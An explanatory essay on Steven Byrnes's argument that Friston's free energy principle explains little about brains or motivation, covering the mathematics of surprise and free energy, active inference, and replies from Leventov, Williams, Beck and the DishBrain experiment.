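# Steven Byrnes's case against the free energy principle as an account of motivation

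## The free energy principle and the part of it that Byrnes rejects

The free energy principle (FEP) is an idea from theoretical neuroscience, due mainly to Karl Friston of University College London. In its broadest form, Friston's claim is that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, whether a bacterium or a person, behaves as though it were minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Friston first proposed the idea for the brain, in the mid-2000s. It has since attracted philosophers, biologists, roboticists and some AI safety researchers, partly because it promises a single account of perception, learning and action.

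Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies the brain's algorithms to help make future artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he argued that the principle does not help anyone understand how brains work. In other writing, he traces human motivation to reward circuitry that the genome builds, and says that AGI designers should study that circuitry.

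### Surprise and free energy

In the technical sense used here, the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to o beforehand. An observation that the model treated as certain has zero surprise, and surprise increases without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, which is a improbable observation and so has high surprise. Surprise is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm.

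To work out p(o), one has to add up every way in which o could have come about. With two possible causes this is easy. For an eye that faces a busy street it is hopeless. Statisticians get round the difficulty by picking a manageable belief q(s) about the hidden causes s and scoring it by its variational free energy, which *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes as:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

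The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief lies from the exact Bayesian answer p(s|o). It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The remaining term is the surprise, so F can never fall below the surprise and equals it only when the belief is exactly right. Both terms contain quantities that nobody can compute, but their sum equals the average, under q, of ln[q(s)/p(s,o)], which requires only the belief and the model's joint probabilities.

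Suppose the chance of rain overnight was 0.3, rain leaves the ground wet with probability 0.9, and a dry night leaves it wet with probability 0.2 (because of sprinklers or street cleaners). The probability of wet ground is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and its surprise is −ln 0.41, or 0.89 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given wet ground is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. Someone who sees the wet ground but still gives rain a probability of 0.3 has a free energy of 1.16 nats. Raising that probability to 0.66 lowers the free energy to 0.89 nats, the minimum possible for this observation.

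Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, an introduction for philosophers, split the same quantity into two penalties, one for straying from what one believed beforehand and one for failing to explain the observation. Applied to the pavement, the split shows why jumping to certainty is a mistake too:

| Belief in rain after seeing wet ground | Penalty for straying from the prior | Penalty for failing to explain the wetness | Free energy (nats) |
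|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

A change of belief can remove only the divergence. The remaining 0.89 nats are the surprise of the observation itself, so getting a lower figure next time requires a different observation. Dry ground, for instance, would have had a surprise of only 0.53 nats. The theory therefore gives action a role, because an agent can lower its free energy either by revising its beliefs to fit the world or by changing the world and so what it observes.

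None of this involves energy in the everyday sense. Physicists devised the mathematics to approximate the behaviour of complicated physical systems. By 1989, Geoffrey Hinton and others had brought the term into machine learning, where the mathematics has the same form but no longer describes heat and work. Machine-learning researchers still routinely use the quantity, with its sign reversed, as the "evidence lower bound". The pavement example contains nothing specific to Friston, and Byrnes does not dispute it.

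### Predictive processing, the principle and active inference

Predictive processing is a family of theories about perception. According to *predictive processing*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, the brain maintains a model of its environment, uses it to predict sensory input, and revises it based on the difference between the prediction and the actual input. Neuroscientists were investigating versions of this for vision in the 1980s and 1990s. In the early 2000s, Friston proposed that neurons in such a system could perform the approximate inference described above.

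That proposal could be wrong. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *The lure of free energy* that the brain might approximate Bayesian reasoning by another technique, such as random sampling, that never calculates free energy. He also points out that any method that brings beliefs close to the Bayesian answer lowers free energy, whether or not the brain computes it. So "perception minimises free energy" may be a bold conjecture about neural mechanisms, or it may be a roundabout way of saying that perception is roughly Bayesian.

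The FEP proper applies much more broadly. According to Mann and colleagues, Friston was writing about the visual cortex in 2003, about almost everything the brain does by 2006, and about almost everything that any living system does by 2012. Ramstead (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *The Free Energy Principle*, extends it to any "thing" that stays the kind of thing it is while it interacts with its surroundings, including rocks, trees and societies. The definition of a thing rests on a boundary, the Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Ramstead writes that any such thing will look to an outside observer as if it minimises surprise, or the free energy that bounds it.

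A simulation by Mann and colleagues illustrates the words "as if". The simulated agent's surface temperature can safely range from −3 to 3 units, and the agent dies at −4 or 4. One version of the agent counteracts every drift in temperature, and its free energy stays around 2 nats. Another acts on coin flips and dies after 80 steps, when its free energy becomes infinite because the model gives a lethal temperature a probability of zero. Neither version computes its free energy. The distribution p here describes how much time the agent's surviving ancestors spent in each state, whereas in the pavement example it represented what a person knows about rain.

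Active inference is a theory of how agents choose what to do. It adds to the free energy principle the assumptions that an agent has beliefs about the future and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. A plan's expected free energy is higher the further its predicted outcomes are from those the agent prefers, and the more uncertainty the plan would leave about later observations. Active inference represents these preferences as a probability distribution, called the prior preference, whereas most theories of decision use a list of utilities.

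Mann and colleagues illustrate the choice with a cat whose owner prefers a distribution in which it is in the kitchen 60% of the time and in the bedroom 40%. A cat placed in the kitchen stays there nine times in ten, while a cat placed in the bedroom is equally likely to be in either room next. The kitchen plan misses the preferred distribution by about 0.23 nats and the bedroom plan by about 0.02. Adding the uncertainty about the cat's next noise, which is nearly the same for both plans, brings the totals to roughly 0.86 and 0.62, so the owner should choose the bedroom. An owner who simply liked the kitchen better and maximised utility would have chosen the kitchen. Under active inference, the agent tries to match a distribution, and the same mathematical object represents both what it expects and what it prefers. Mann and colleagues call this unorthodox and in need of justification. Byrnes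 later objected most strongly to the same point, arguing that people can want a thing without expecting it.

Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle (FEP) are easy to confuse, and their proponents have sometimes added to the confusion. Mann and colleagues use "active inference" for the whole framework and treat the FEP as its best-known tenet. A reader's comment on Schwarz's essay quotes Friston telling an interviewer in 2018 that his group had started calling the principle itself "active inference", partly because the name sounded less pretentious. The Alignment Forum entry instead treats active inference as a generalisation of predictive processing, and the FEP as a generalisation of active inference.

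The nesting can make evidence for a narrow theory look like evidence for the broader ones. Experiments on the visual cortex support predictive processing at most, not a claim about every living system. Mann and colleagues point out that the case for the biological version rests on mathematical argument, with no earlier record of successful modelling behind it. Friston accepts a similar division. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present the principle as a general description of things and reserve falsifiability chiefly for the specific models that researchers build with it. The LessWrong entry *free energy principle* likewise calls predictive processing and active inference "process theories", which are testable proposals about how a particular system minimises free energy.

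Eli Sennesh, a researcher in the field whom Byrnes thanks for trying to explain the theory to him, had made the point more bluntly in the discussion of Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018). Sennesh wrote that Friston trained as a physicist and wants the principle to be more like a physical law than a computer program, so almost any program that does this kind of inference and includes some actions will count as an implementation. Sennesh meant this as a clarification, but it describes most of what Byrnes thinks is wrong with the principle, which he calls a tautology.

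### Learning with and without the right answer

Byrnes relies throughout on a distinction from machine learning. In supervised learning, the learner guesses and then learns the right answer, so the error shows which way to correct the guess and by how much. Prediction works the same way but needs no teacher, because what happens next supplies the answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. A child who expects a dropped ball to bounce, and sees it land with a thud, knows what the better prediction would have been.

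In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner acts and receives a reward, a number that scores how well things went. The learner isn't told which action would have been best, just as a diner who dislikes the soup doesn't find out whether another dish would have been better. It therefore has to experiment, and to balance trying new actions against repeating ones that have worked.

Part of a reinforcement learner can use supervised learning. Many reinforcement learners have an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Byrnes grants that the critic does a form of supervised learning, because it is trained on the error in its estimate, but the actor cannot learn this way. He places the human critic mainly around the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the predictive model of the world mainly around the cortex. If he is right, a single equation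 for perception and action describes parts of the brain that learn from different signals and sit in different places. The equation could still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to how the brain works.

### The post, its revisions and its target

Byrnes's post appeared in the week of 27 February 2023. Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* followed on 3 March and responds to the post section by section. Leventov found none of the arguments both valid and strong, but he conceded that active inference fails as a fully general theory of agency. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is also wrong in general but still useful.

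Byrnes has revised the text several times since. In May 2023 he added a note listing his sources on the theory: mainly Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, Jakob Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*, Mark Solms's *The Hidden Spring*, Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made* and Anil Seth's *Being You*, along with a number of papers, some of them Friston's, and blog posts. Most of these are books for general readers, and the list omits the standard textbook, which Friston wrote with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo. Popular books are fair evidence for Byrnes's complaint about careless use of "prediction" in the literature, but weaker evidence about what the mathematics can or cannot express.

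Byrnes added the section on wanting and expecting in December 2024, so Leventov's 2023 reply could not have addressed it. In June 2026 he made two older passages more precise. In the first, about an imagined lizard that seeks warm or cool spots, he now stipulates that the lizard's brain literally runs PPO, a standard RL algorithm. His exchange with Leventov led to this clarification. In the second, he now specifies that "explicit prediction" means prediction in the ordinary sense, like the predictions of a forecaster or a prediction market.

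Byrnes accepts that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, has a model that makes explicit predictions about incoming sensation and learns from the errors. He notes that people well outside Friston's circle, such as Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun, think so too. He also accepts that the cortex interprets its input in a way at least loosely like Bayesian inference. His example is an illusion in which people see a blue-tinted disc on a background that is actually uniformly white, because they see the model's best interpretation, which contains a disc. He agrees that the model includes a person's own actions, since someone about to stand up predicts that the chair will shift and that the muscles will carry out the plan. He has no objection if a neuroscientist working on the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus approximate Bayesian inference uses a term labelled "variational free energy"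 in the calculations.

Byrnes objects to the FEP as a "grand unified theory of the whole brain", one that covers even the brainstem circuit that regulates the heartbeat. He mainly disputes its usefulness and does not say that it is false. He calls it a bad place to start, and says that engineers reason better about a thermostat or a learning algorithm in the ordinary terms of their field. He adds that every concrete claim he has come across about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. A small part of the text, on learning and on wanting and expecting, goes further and makes claims about how minds work.

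The post therefore does not set out a rival theory of motivation. Byrnes had begun publishing his own theory a year earlier in the series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", and he released a new version of the series in January 2026. There he locates the sources of motivation in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. His criticism of the FEP and his theory of motivation support each other less than their common author might suggest. The FEP could be useless to neuroscientists even if Byrnes were wrong about the hypothalamus, and if the genome did specify a rich set of drives, a follower of Friston would simply write them down as prior preferences.

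## The argument that a principle true of every organism explains little about brains

Byrnes's general argument starts from the premise that no observation could refute the FEP, which its defenders concede. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* cites Friston and the researcher Beren Millidge on this point. Byrnes doesn't consider it a serious flaw, since Fermat's Last Theorem also follows from axioms by logic alone and nobody objects to the theorem for that reason.

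Byrnes concludes from the concession that one can ignore the principle. Anything that follows from the FEP also follows from the premises used to prove it, which he loosely describes as having homeostasis (the ability to keep internal conditions steady) and bodily integrity. Anyone can reason directly from those premises without mentioning free energy, so the only remaining question is whether mentioning it helps.

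The same reasoning can be used to test claims that the FEP implies organisms do X. One can try to imagine a very simple thing that holds itself together without doing X. If such a thing is possible, the FEP does not imply X.

### Noether's theorem and mathematical trivia

To judge how helpful the free energy principle is, Byrnes compares two other statements that are true by logic alone. One is Noether's theorem, which says that every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. The other is a pointless piece of mathematical trivia; the fact that 111,111,111 squared is 12,345,678,987,654,321 would be an example. A physicist could avoid mentioning either, but avoiding Noether's theorem would be silly because it keeps coming up in other work.

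His example is a molecule floating undisturbed in space, whose angular momentum stays constant. In quantum mechanics, the average of a quantity J changes at the rate (i/ħ)⟨HJ − JH⟩, where H is the operator for energy. If turning the molecule doesn't change its energy, HJ equals JH for angular momentum, and the rate is zero. The same calculation works for the quantity belonging to any other symmetry, which proves the general theorem. Someone proving the particular fact without Noether's theorem would therefore end up writing Noether's proof anyway, whereas the trivia comes up only if someone mentions it.

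Byrnes considers the FEP trivial because he has not yet found a claim about the brain's algorithms that needs it. For example, the idea that the cortex predicts its input and learns from the errors is older than the FEP and makes sense without it.

One reader of the post doubted that the FEP belongs in a comparison with Noether's theorem, which physics textbooks state and prove. The reader had searched the primary literature on the FEP for a similar exposition and found none. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found specific technical problems in the FEP publications they examined, but say these don't conclusively rule out the general ideas. If the derivations have gaps, Byrnes has conceded more about the principle than is justified.

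Millidge suggests a different way to judge a principle that nothing can refute. In physics, the action is a number calculated for a path from a formula called the Lagrangian, and the principle of least action identifies the path a particle takes. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Millidge invents a rival "Principle of Prime Action", on which the action is always a prime number. Nobody could refute that either, since for any observed path some Lagrangian gives a prime. But least action works with very simple Lagrangians (for a free particle, just the kinetic energy), while prime action needs contrived ones. So unfalsifiable principles can still be better or worse, depending on how simply they let us describe the world. This standard is more lenient than Byrnes's, because a principle could meet it without making anyone's daily work easier.

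### The parody about Hamiltonian mechanics

A commenter on LessWrong applied the post's objections to Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics in terms of positions, momenta and total energy. By the same reasoning, Hamiltonian mechanics is almost an unfalsifiable tautology, and because it applies to both atoms and stars, it is probably a bad starting point for understanding atoms. It could also be faulted because particles are easier to think about in ordinary space than in the theory's abstract space, and because it lumps together positions and momenta, which are very different things. Since physicists rightly value Hamiltonian mechanics, the commenter suspected that Byrnes's objections would condemn any abstract theory.

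Byrnes replied that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test. A friend who refused to learn it, he said, would run into nearly every part of it anyway when trying to answer practical questions about physical systems, for instance when doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities are conserved. He granted that Hamiltonian mechanics makes some things harder to think about and others much easier, but in his experience the FEP only makes things harder.

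Byrnes objects to the statement that an agent learns an internal model of its environment "in order to minimize free energy". He compares it to saying that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", which nobody would say, because Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything and burning hydrogen is a particular fact about stars.

The parody succeeds against part of the post. It shows that being a tautology and applying to everything are not faults in themselves, and Byrnes's defence relies entirely on usefulness. The parody also depends on a disputed kinship between the FEP and classical mechanics. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, observe that the literature constantly links the FEP to Hamilton's principle, the general form of least action, but argue that the FEP is not a successor to that principle.

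In *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), who defend the FEP, argue that for systems made of coupled objects it is more tractable than working explicitly with random dynamical systems, the standard mathematics of things that change partly by chance. If they are right, the FEP helps some physicists, but Byrnes was asking whether it helps explain brains.

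### Bacteria, rocks and the organism that never learns

Byrnes wants to know, among other things, how curiosity works in humans, what borderline personality disorder is, and what the neurons running from the retrosplenial cortex to the superior colliculus (a part of the midbrain) are signalling. None of these questions resembles a question about bacteria. Because the FEP applies equally well to bacteria and humans, he finds it odd to expect it to be a helpful first step toward answering them.

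A reader pointed out that the laws of physics also apply to any two things. Byrnes conceded that his line had been "a bit of a cheap shot" and gave a better version, in which how widely a principle applies matters less than how much it rules out. The laws of physics are an extremely strong constraint because, together with a system's starting state, they determine what it will do, whereas homeostasis and bodily integrity determine very little. A system that has both may or may not explore its surroundings, or turn on the light in a dark room. Another reader added that general physics is useful for understanding both bacteria and humans because it rules out behaviour that would otherwise be conceivable, such as getting energy from nothing.

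Byrnes uses a toy organism to apply the check from the start of the argument. The organism is a very simple creature that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It would have no use for machinery that learns about its surroundings, so it would not evolve any. He admits that the case is unrealistic, but it is possible in principle, and the creature would keep itself intact and satisfy the FEP like anything else. The FEP therefore cannot imply that organisms learn. A charitable reader might take the claim to be that learning is often useful, but that was already obvious.

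Roman Leventov objected that the FEP does imply learning, even in rocks. A rock's temperature tracks that of the surrounding air, which in the FEP's terms makes the rock's temperature an inference about the air. This keeps the implication true by broadening "learning" to include a rock warming up in the sun. In that sense of the word, saying that brains learn doesn't distinguish them from rocks, and neuroscientists still have to find out separately how brains store memories and form predictions.

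### Williams on redescription and mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Williams made a more careful version of this complaint before Byrnes's post appeared. *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* (Williams, 2021) criticises the claims that everything that maintains itself must minimise free energy and that this tells us how the brain works. Friston calls the route from the first claim to the second the "high road" to predictive processing, as opposed to the "low road" of ordinary evidence.

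The high road has three stages. Living things must stay in states in which they can survive. An observer who samples a living thing at random will therefore usually find it in such states, so survival means avoiding improbable, or "surprising", ones. Since an organism cannot calculate surprise directly, it must minimise free energy instead.

Williams argues that the conclusion has two readings. On the Descriptive FEP, one can describe any self-maintaining system *as if* it minimised free energy. On the Explanatory FEP, such systems have mechanisms that carry out the minimisation, using probabilistic models and approximate Bayesian inference. The three stages support only the descriptive reading, because each redescribes the fact that the system persists. The explanatory reading would tell us something about brains, but it is false as a general claim. The Watt governor, a device of spinning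 arms, keeps a steam engine's output steady. Engineers understand it well enough to build one, and nothing in it performs Bayesian inference. The argument gets from the principle to the brain only by switching from the descriptive sense of "minimises free energy" to the explanatory one.

Williams also lists what predictive coding, the best-known theory of this family, has to add to the FEP. It assumes that the brain's model is hierarchical, that its probability distributions are bell curves, and that its beliefs factorise in a particular way within and between levels. Any of these assumptions could be false of the brain. Williams does not object to proposing that the neocortex minimises free energy and then testing the proposal, and Byrnes makes nearly the same exception. But Byrnes reports that the FEP has never helped him, which a defender can attribute to his habits of thought. Williams's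 objection doesn't depend on the reader, because he identifies a step in the argument that doesn't follow.

An anonymous reviewer told Williams that sciences often explain things by abstract reasoning that ignores mechanism. Fisher's principle explains the roughly equal numbers of males and females in most species this way. If males are scarce, parents who produce sons get more grandchildren, so the ratio drifts back towards one to one, whatever the biological machinery. Jakob Hohwy makes a related comparison in *A preposterous principle?*, between the universal ambitions of the FEP and the theory of evolution. But Fisher's argument predicts a definite ratio, and a species with three females to each male would show that one of its assumptions fails there. The FEP on its own assumes only that the organism persists, and it predicts nothing so definite. It can make predictions like Fisher's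 once someone adds assumptions about a particular brain, but then those assumptions explain the result.

*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022; revised June 2025) is the fullest reply to this family of objections. Critics had accused users of the FEP of mistaking the map for the territory, or treating features of a model as features of the thing modelled. Ramstead and his colleagues argue that this accusation is itself a fallacy, since the FEP is openly a model of systems that look as though they model their surroundings. This is a fair defence of anyone who claims only that systems look as though they do so. It doesn't meet Williams's argument, because a scientist who limits the claim in this way has accepted the descriptive reading and given up the high road.

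Leventov warned that judging the FEP on work from before 2022 may be unfair, because its theorists have since moved from describing a system's states to describing its whole path through time. Aguilera, Millidge and others had given them reason to by arguing that the older formulation is uninformative about the dynamics of many physical systems. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds to that argument and grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct on the two points it examines. The newer formulation may well fix that problem, but it is still a way of describing systems, so Williams's question about mechanisms also applies to it.

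### Beck's defence that the aim is a definition

Jeff Beck, another commenter, thought the charge of tautology missed the purpose of the research. In *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, he says the aim is to find a good mathematical definition of an agent, or of any other thing, that is compatible with known physics. Definitions are tautologies, so proponents can accept the label cheerfully.

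Beck compared the situation with Russell's paradox. Mathematicians once found it obvious that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Mathematicians discovered the mistake only by trying to formalise set theory. Beck thought our everyday notions of belief and agency could hide a similar contradiction, and that nobody will know until someone writes down how matter can have a belief.

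He added that RL defines an agent badly. It assumes where the agent ends and the world begins, so it gives no way to decide whether a person's mind stops at the skull, the fingertips or the things arranged on the desk. It also explains behaviour by beliefs and rewards together, so when a prediction fails, nobody can tell which was wrong without further assumptions. The FEP instead defines an agent by the statistics of what crosses its boundary.

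Byrnes answered that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. If he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict everything it would do without settling what its "beliefs" are. His own beliefs are sometimes unclear, such as when he denies something but acts as if it were true, and they would remain unclear even to someone who knew exactly how his brain worked. A rigorous definition of belief wouldn't tell anyone how the brain works or how to build an AGI. He also suspects that the line where an agent ends is arbitrary and that there is nothing to define.

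Byrnes said that if somebody used the FEP to define "agent" in a way that includes a person but not a rock or a flame, he would try to restate the definition without the FEP. If that proved impossible or hopelessly convoluted, he would count it as the first good reason to talk about the principle.

Beck's defence is coherent, but it gives up most of what Byrnes was attacking. Beck himself says that the FEP seems to add very little to RL, because its proponents want to understand how mind arises from matter, not design better agents. He calls it "physics inspired philosophy of mind". The definition also doesn't yet draw the line that Byrnes asked for. Leventov pointed out that the principle covers rocks too, and Ramstead has summarised one mathematical result as showing that almost any system with enough dimensions has a Markov blanket, the boundary on which the definition depends. That breadth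 suits a theory of things in general, but it means that the boundary alone does little to distinguish agents from other things.

### Leventov's case for a general framework

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov says that he doesn't understand what it would mean for a framework to be a "starting point". He values the FEP as a common vocabulary for classifying narrower theories. He argues that people who want to make AI safe need such a vocabulary because they don't know whether the first AGI will be an RL agent, a transformer, a swarm or something else, or how its design will change afterwards. He also names thermodynamic machine learning and the principle of maximal coding rate reduction as candidates, so his argument supports having some general framework more than it supports the FEP.

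Leventov agreed that the FEP is a tautology but denied that active inference is one, because it adds assumptions about beliefs and plans. Byrnes then asked for an example of something that keeps itself intact but isn't an active inference agent. He would have guessed a room with a thermostat and a heater, but Leventov had already counted that as an active inference agent. Leventov said this was because active inference mathematically generalises simple feedback control, much as semigroups generalise groups in algebra. The more systems active inference covers in this way, the closer it comes to sharing the FEP's problem, which is that a principle true of every organism explains little about brains.

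They also argued about whether a unified theory of the brain is desirable. Byrnes compared it to a unified theory of the body. The shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, and he feels no need for a single explanation of both. Another reader objected that biology does have such explanations, because cells, DNA and evolution account for both shoulders and kidneys, though this reader also suspected the FEP of being a false unification. Leventov argued that anyone who wants to predict what a whole brain will do must combine the accounts of its parts, and that doing this informally in one's head is less reliable than using a theory that others can test. Byrnes replied that a description of seven connected components, including how they interact, is already an account of the whole.

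When pressed, Leventov said that active inference fails for decisions under cognitive dissonance, when a person's beliefs are inconsistent with each other, and that it probably sheds little light on memory. Byrnes welcomed the answer and told him that treating active inference as a model that may or may not fit arguably put him outside the group the post was criticising. Leventov also concedes that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the FEP to active inference. He prefers to regard active inference as inspired by the FEP rather than derived from it, which is close to Williams's conclusion.

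### Neurons in a dish that may have learned Pong

Byrnes asked for one claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to state with the FEP. Leventov offered DishBrain, an experiment that Brett Kagan, Friston and colleagues published in *Neuron* in October 2022. They grew human or rodent neurons on a dense array of electrodes and connected the culture to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. The electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture, and the culture's firing moved the paddle.

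The culture received irregular stimulation at 150 millivolts and 5 hertz when it missed the ball, and regular stimulation at 75 millivolts and 100 hertz after a hit. No food or drug rewarded success. The experiment relied on reasoning from active inference that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, and missing the ball brings noise, they should come to miss less often. Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions, and said further experiments showed that structured feedback was important.

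A reader of Leventov's reply was unimpressed by the Pong results. The cultures seemed to average about one hit per rally, and did only slightly better from the sixth minute to the twentieth than in the first five. The paddle seemed to fill almost half the screen. A paddle that meets the ball by luck with probability p averages p/(1 − p) hits before a miss, which is 1 when p is 0.50 and 0.8 when p is 0.45. On that rough model, a culture that had learned nothing would average about one hit, and improving from 1 to 1.2 would only require p to rise from 0.50 to 0.55. An effect that small could still be real if the trained cultures reliably beat the controls, but it would be far from playing Pong well. The reader acknowledged that they might have misunderstood the paper, and Leventov admitted that he had only skimmed it beyond the abstract and had deferred to its results.

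Byrnes was harsher. He believes that the neurons did not learn the game, and that the researchers used p-hacking (trying many analyses until one gives a significant result) and cherry-picking to make it look as if they had. He cited a published critique, but agreed when another commenter pointed out that it only discussed the use of words such as "sentience" and "intelligence" and did not analyze the experiment. His accusation therefore rests on his own reading and that of a few other LessWrong users, which is thin support for such a serious charge.

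The commenter then asked whether a sound result would change Byrnes's mind about active inference in the cortex, and Byrnes said no. He thinks of the cortex as an intricate, genetically specified machine for running a learning algorithm, and of a cell culture as that machine taken to pieces. To him, studying a culture to learn how the brain learns is like shaking a dumpster full of car parts to see whether the car drives.

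He would also suspect the stimulation itself, because the two signals differed in voltage and frequency as well as regularity, and neurons might respond to voltage and frequency for reasons of basic electrophysiology. Separating these explanations would require signals that differed only in predictability. Even if many experiments showed that predictability mattered, he would guess that the effect was specific to the type of neuron in the dish. If that guess were also wrong, he would return to the analogy of the dismantled car.

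His remaining reason concerns the meaning of "surprise". People seek out stage magic and toys that behave strangely, so they don't always act to avoid failed predictions. Defenders respond that surprise in the technical sense includes departures from the body's healthy state, such as being cold or hungry. Byrnes answers that they then can't claim the Pong result as support, because it depends on surprise in the sense of unpredictable input. This is his best point about the experiment, because it holds whether or not the cultures learned. The dumpster comparison is weaker, because it explains why a failure to learn would tell us little about intact brains, but a pile of loose parts that did learn to drive would be very interesting.

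Leventov himself made a concession that further weakens DishBrain as an answer to the challenge. He argued that a uniform culture has no regions or pathways for a neuroscientist to appeal to, so the only choices are to use a theory like active inference or to simulate every neuron, which he said had failed even for a roundworm with 302 of them. But he allowed that a form of RL that also rewards varied behaviour would describe the culture equally well, and he preferred active inference for other reasons, chiefly that its concepts are easier to interpret. The experiment might still show that active inference is a good source of ideas, since the theory suggested what feedback to try, but it does not provide a claim that only the FEP makes easy to state.

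## Thought experiments and formal results on prediction, reward and desire

### Thermostats and weather forecasts

Byrnes also tests the usefulness of active inference on well-understood machines. One is a thermostat whose metal coil moves with the temperature and turns on a heater when the room gets too cold. He asks what happens if the coil is a bit sticky, if two thermostats share a heater through an AND or OR gate, and if the heater can turn on only once an hour.

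Suppose one thermostat is set to 18 degrees and the other to 21. An AND gate runs the heater only when both signal for heat, which happens only below 18 degrees, so the room stays near 18. An OR gate runs it when either signals, so the room stays near 21. A sticky coil makes the temperature swing more widely around the setting. With the hourly limit, a room set to 18 degrees that loses 3 degrees an hour could cool to about 15 before the heater starts again.

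In active inference terms, the system "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes bets that anyone who thinks about thermostats this way will struggle with the quiz. One thermostat "predicts" 18 degrees and the other 21, and which prediction comes true depends on which of the two gates is used. Anyone who has worked out what the gate does has already solved the problem as a control engineer would.

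Byrnes adds that he once designed an unusually complicated control system without using active inference, and that none of the engineers he worked with ever mentioned the method. This is weaker evidence, since most of them had probably never learned it.

Leventov conceded most of this when Byrnes pressed him. He agreed that the active inference description of a thermostat is unhelpful, but denied that it is incorrect. He said that, strictly, the thermostat predicts (or prefers) a distribution of temperatures and acts to match it. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he also argued that control theory is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained neural networks, because nobody designed them part by part. Byrnes didn't dispute that. He doesn't want a control theory of the whole brain, only for people to describe feedback loops as feedback loops where the brain contains them.

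Byrnes contrasts the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather, calling the computer's predictions explicit and the thermostat's implicit. The computer produces a signal that approximates a later one, and when the two disagree, the model has to change. Interfering with the outcome would be cheating, and Byrnes alludes to a scandal on the prediction market Polymarket that involved a hairdryer. A thermostat does interfere with the outcome, because when a room is too cold at 15 degrees, it turns on the heater rather than lowering its setting to 15.

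Byrnes thinks that writers on predictive processing underrate prediction because they use the word for both what the human cortex does and what a thermostat does. The cortex can build a model of the world and consult it to plan ahead, and this ability no longer stands out if thermostats are also said to predict. Leventov objected that Byrnes had not defined "explicit" and "implicit" and was offering an intuition, not an argument. That objection was fair in 2023, but the comparison with forecasting now provides a usable test, which is whether a mismatch changes the model or the world.

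### The lizard and the equivalence with reinforcement learning

Byrnes makes a similar argument about his imagined lizard, which moves between warm and cool spots. In the June 2026 version, its reward is the negative squared difference between its body temperature and a set temperature. If the set temperature is 30 degrees, the reward is −9 at 27 degrees and −1 at 29. The lizard's brain runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected, while limiting how far each update can change behaviour.

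Leventov first replied that imposing RL on a lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. Byrnes answered that he wasn't imposing anything. He asked Leventov to imagine finding every line of the textbook PPO algorithm in the lizard's neurons, including a group of cells that doubles a penalty when behaviour changes too fast. Byrnes argued that someone who says this brain runs PPO understands it far better than someone who says it predicts a constant temperature. Leventov admitted that he had skipped over the stipulation that the lizard's brain runs RL, and agreed that the RL description is more precise.

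Apart from its value as a common vocabulary, Leventov had a formal reason for preferring active inference, which is that it contains RL as a special case. Barp and colleagues (2022), in *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*, name the two parts of a plan's expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is how far the plan's predicted outcomes diverge from the prior preference, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the true state of the world. When observations leave no doubt about that state, only risk remains. Minimising risk underlies maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a learner seeks reward but also gets credit for keeping its actions varied.

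Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show how reward enters. They start from a reward function R and make the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how strongly the agent cares about reward. Apart from a constant, the risk of a plan is then:

−β × (expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted states)

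The agent therefore lowers its risk by seeking reward and by keeping its future states varied. For the lizard, this recipe gives a bell-shaped preference centred on 30 degrees. The curve narrows as β increases, and in the limit the agent maximises reward and uses variety only to break ties.

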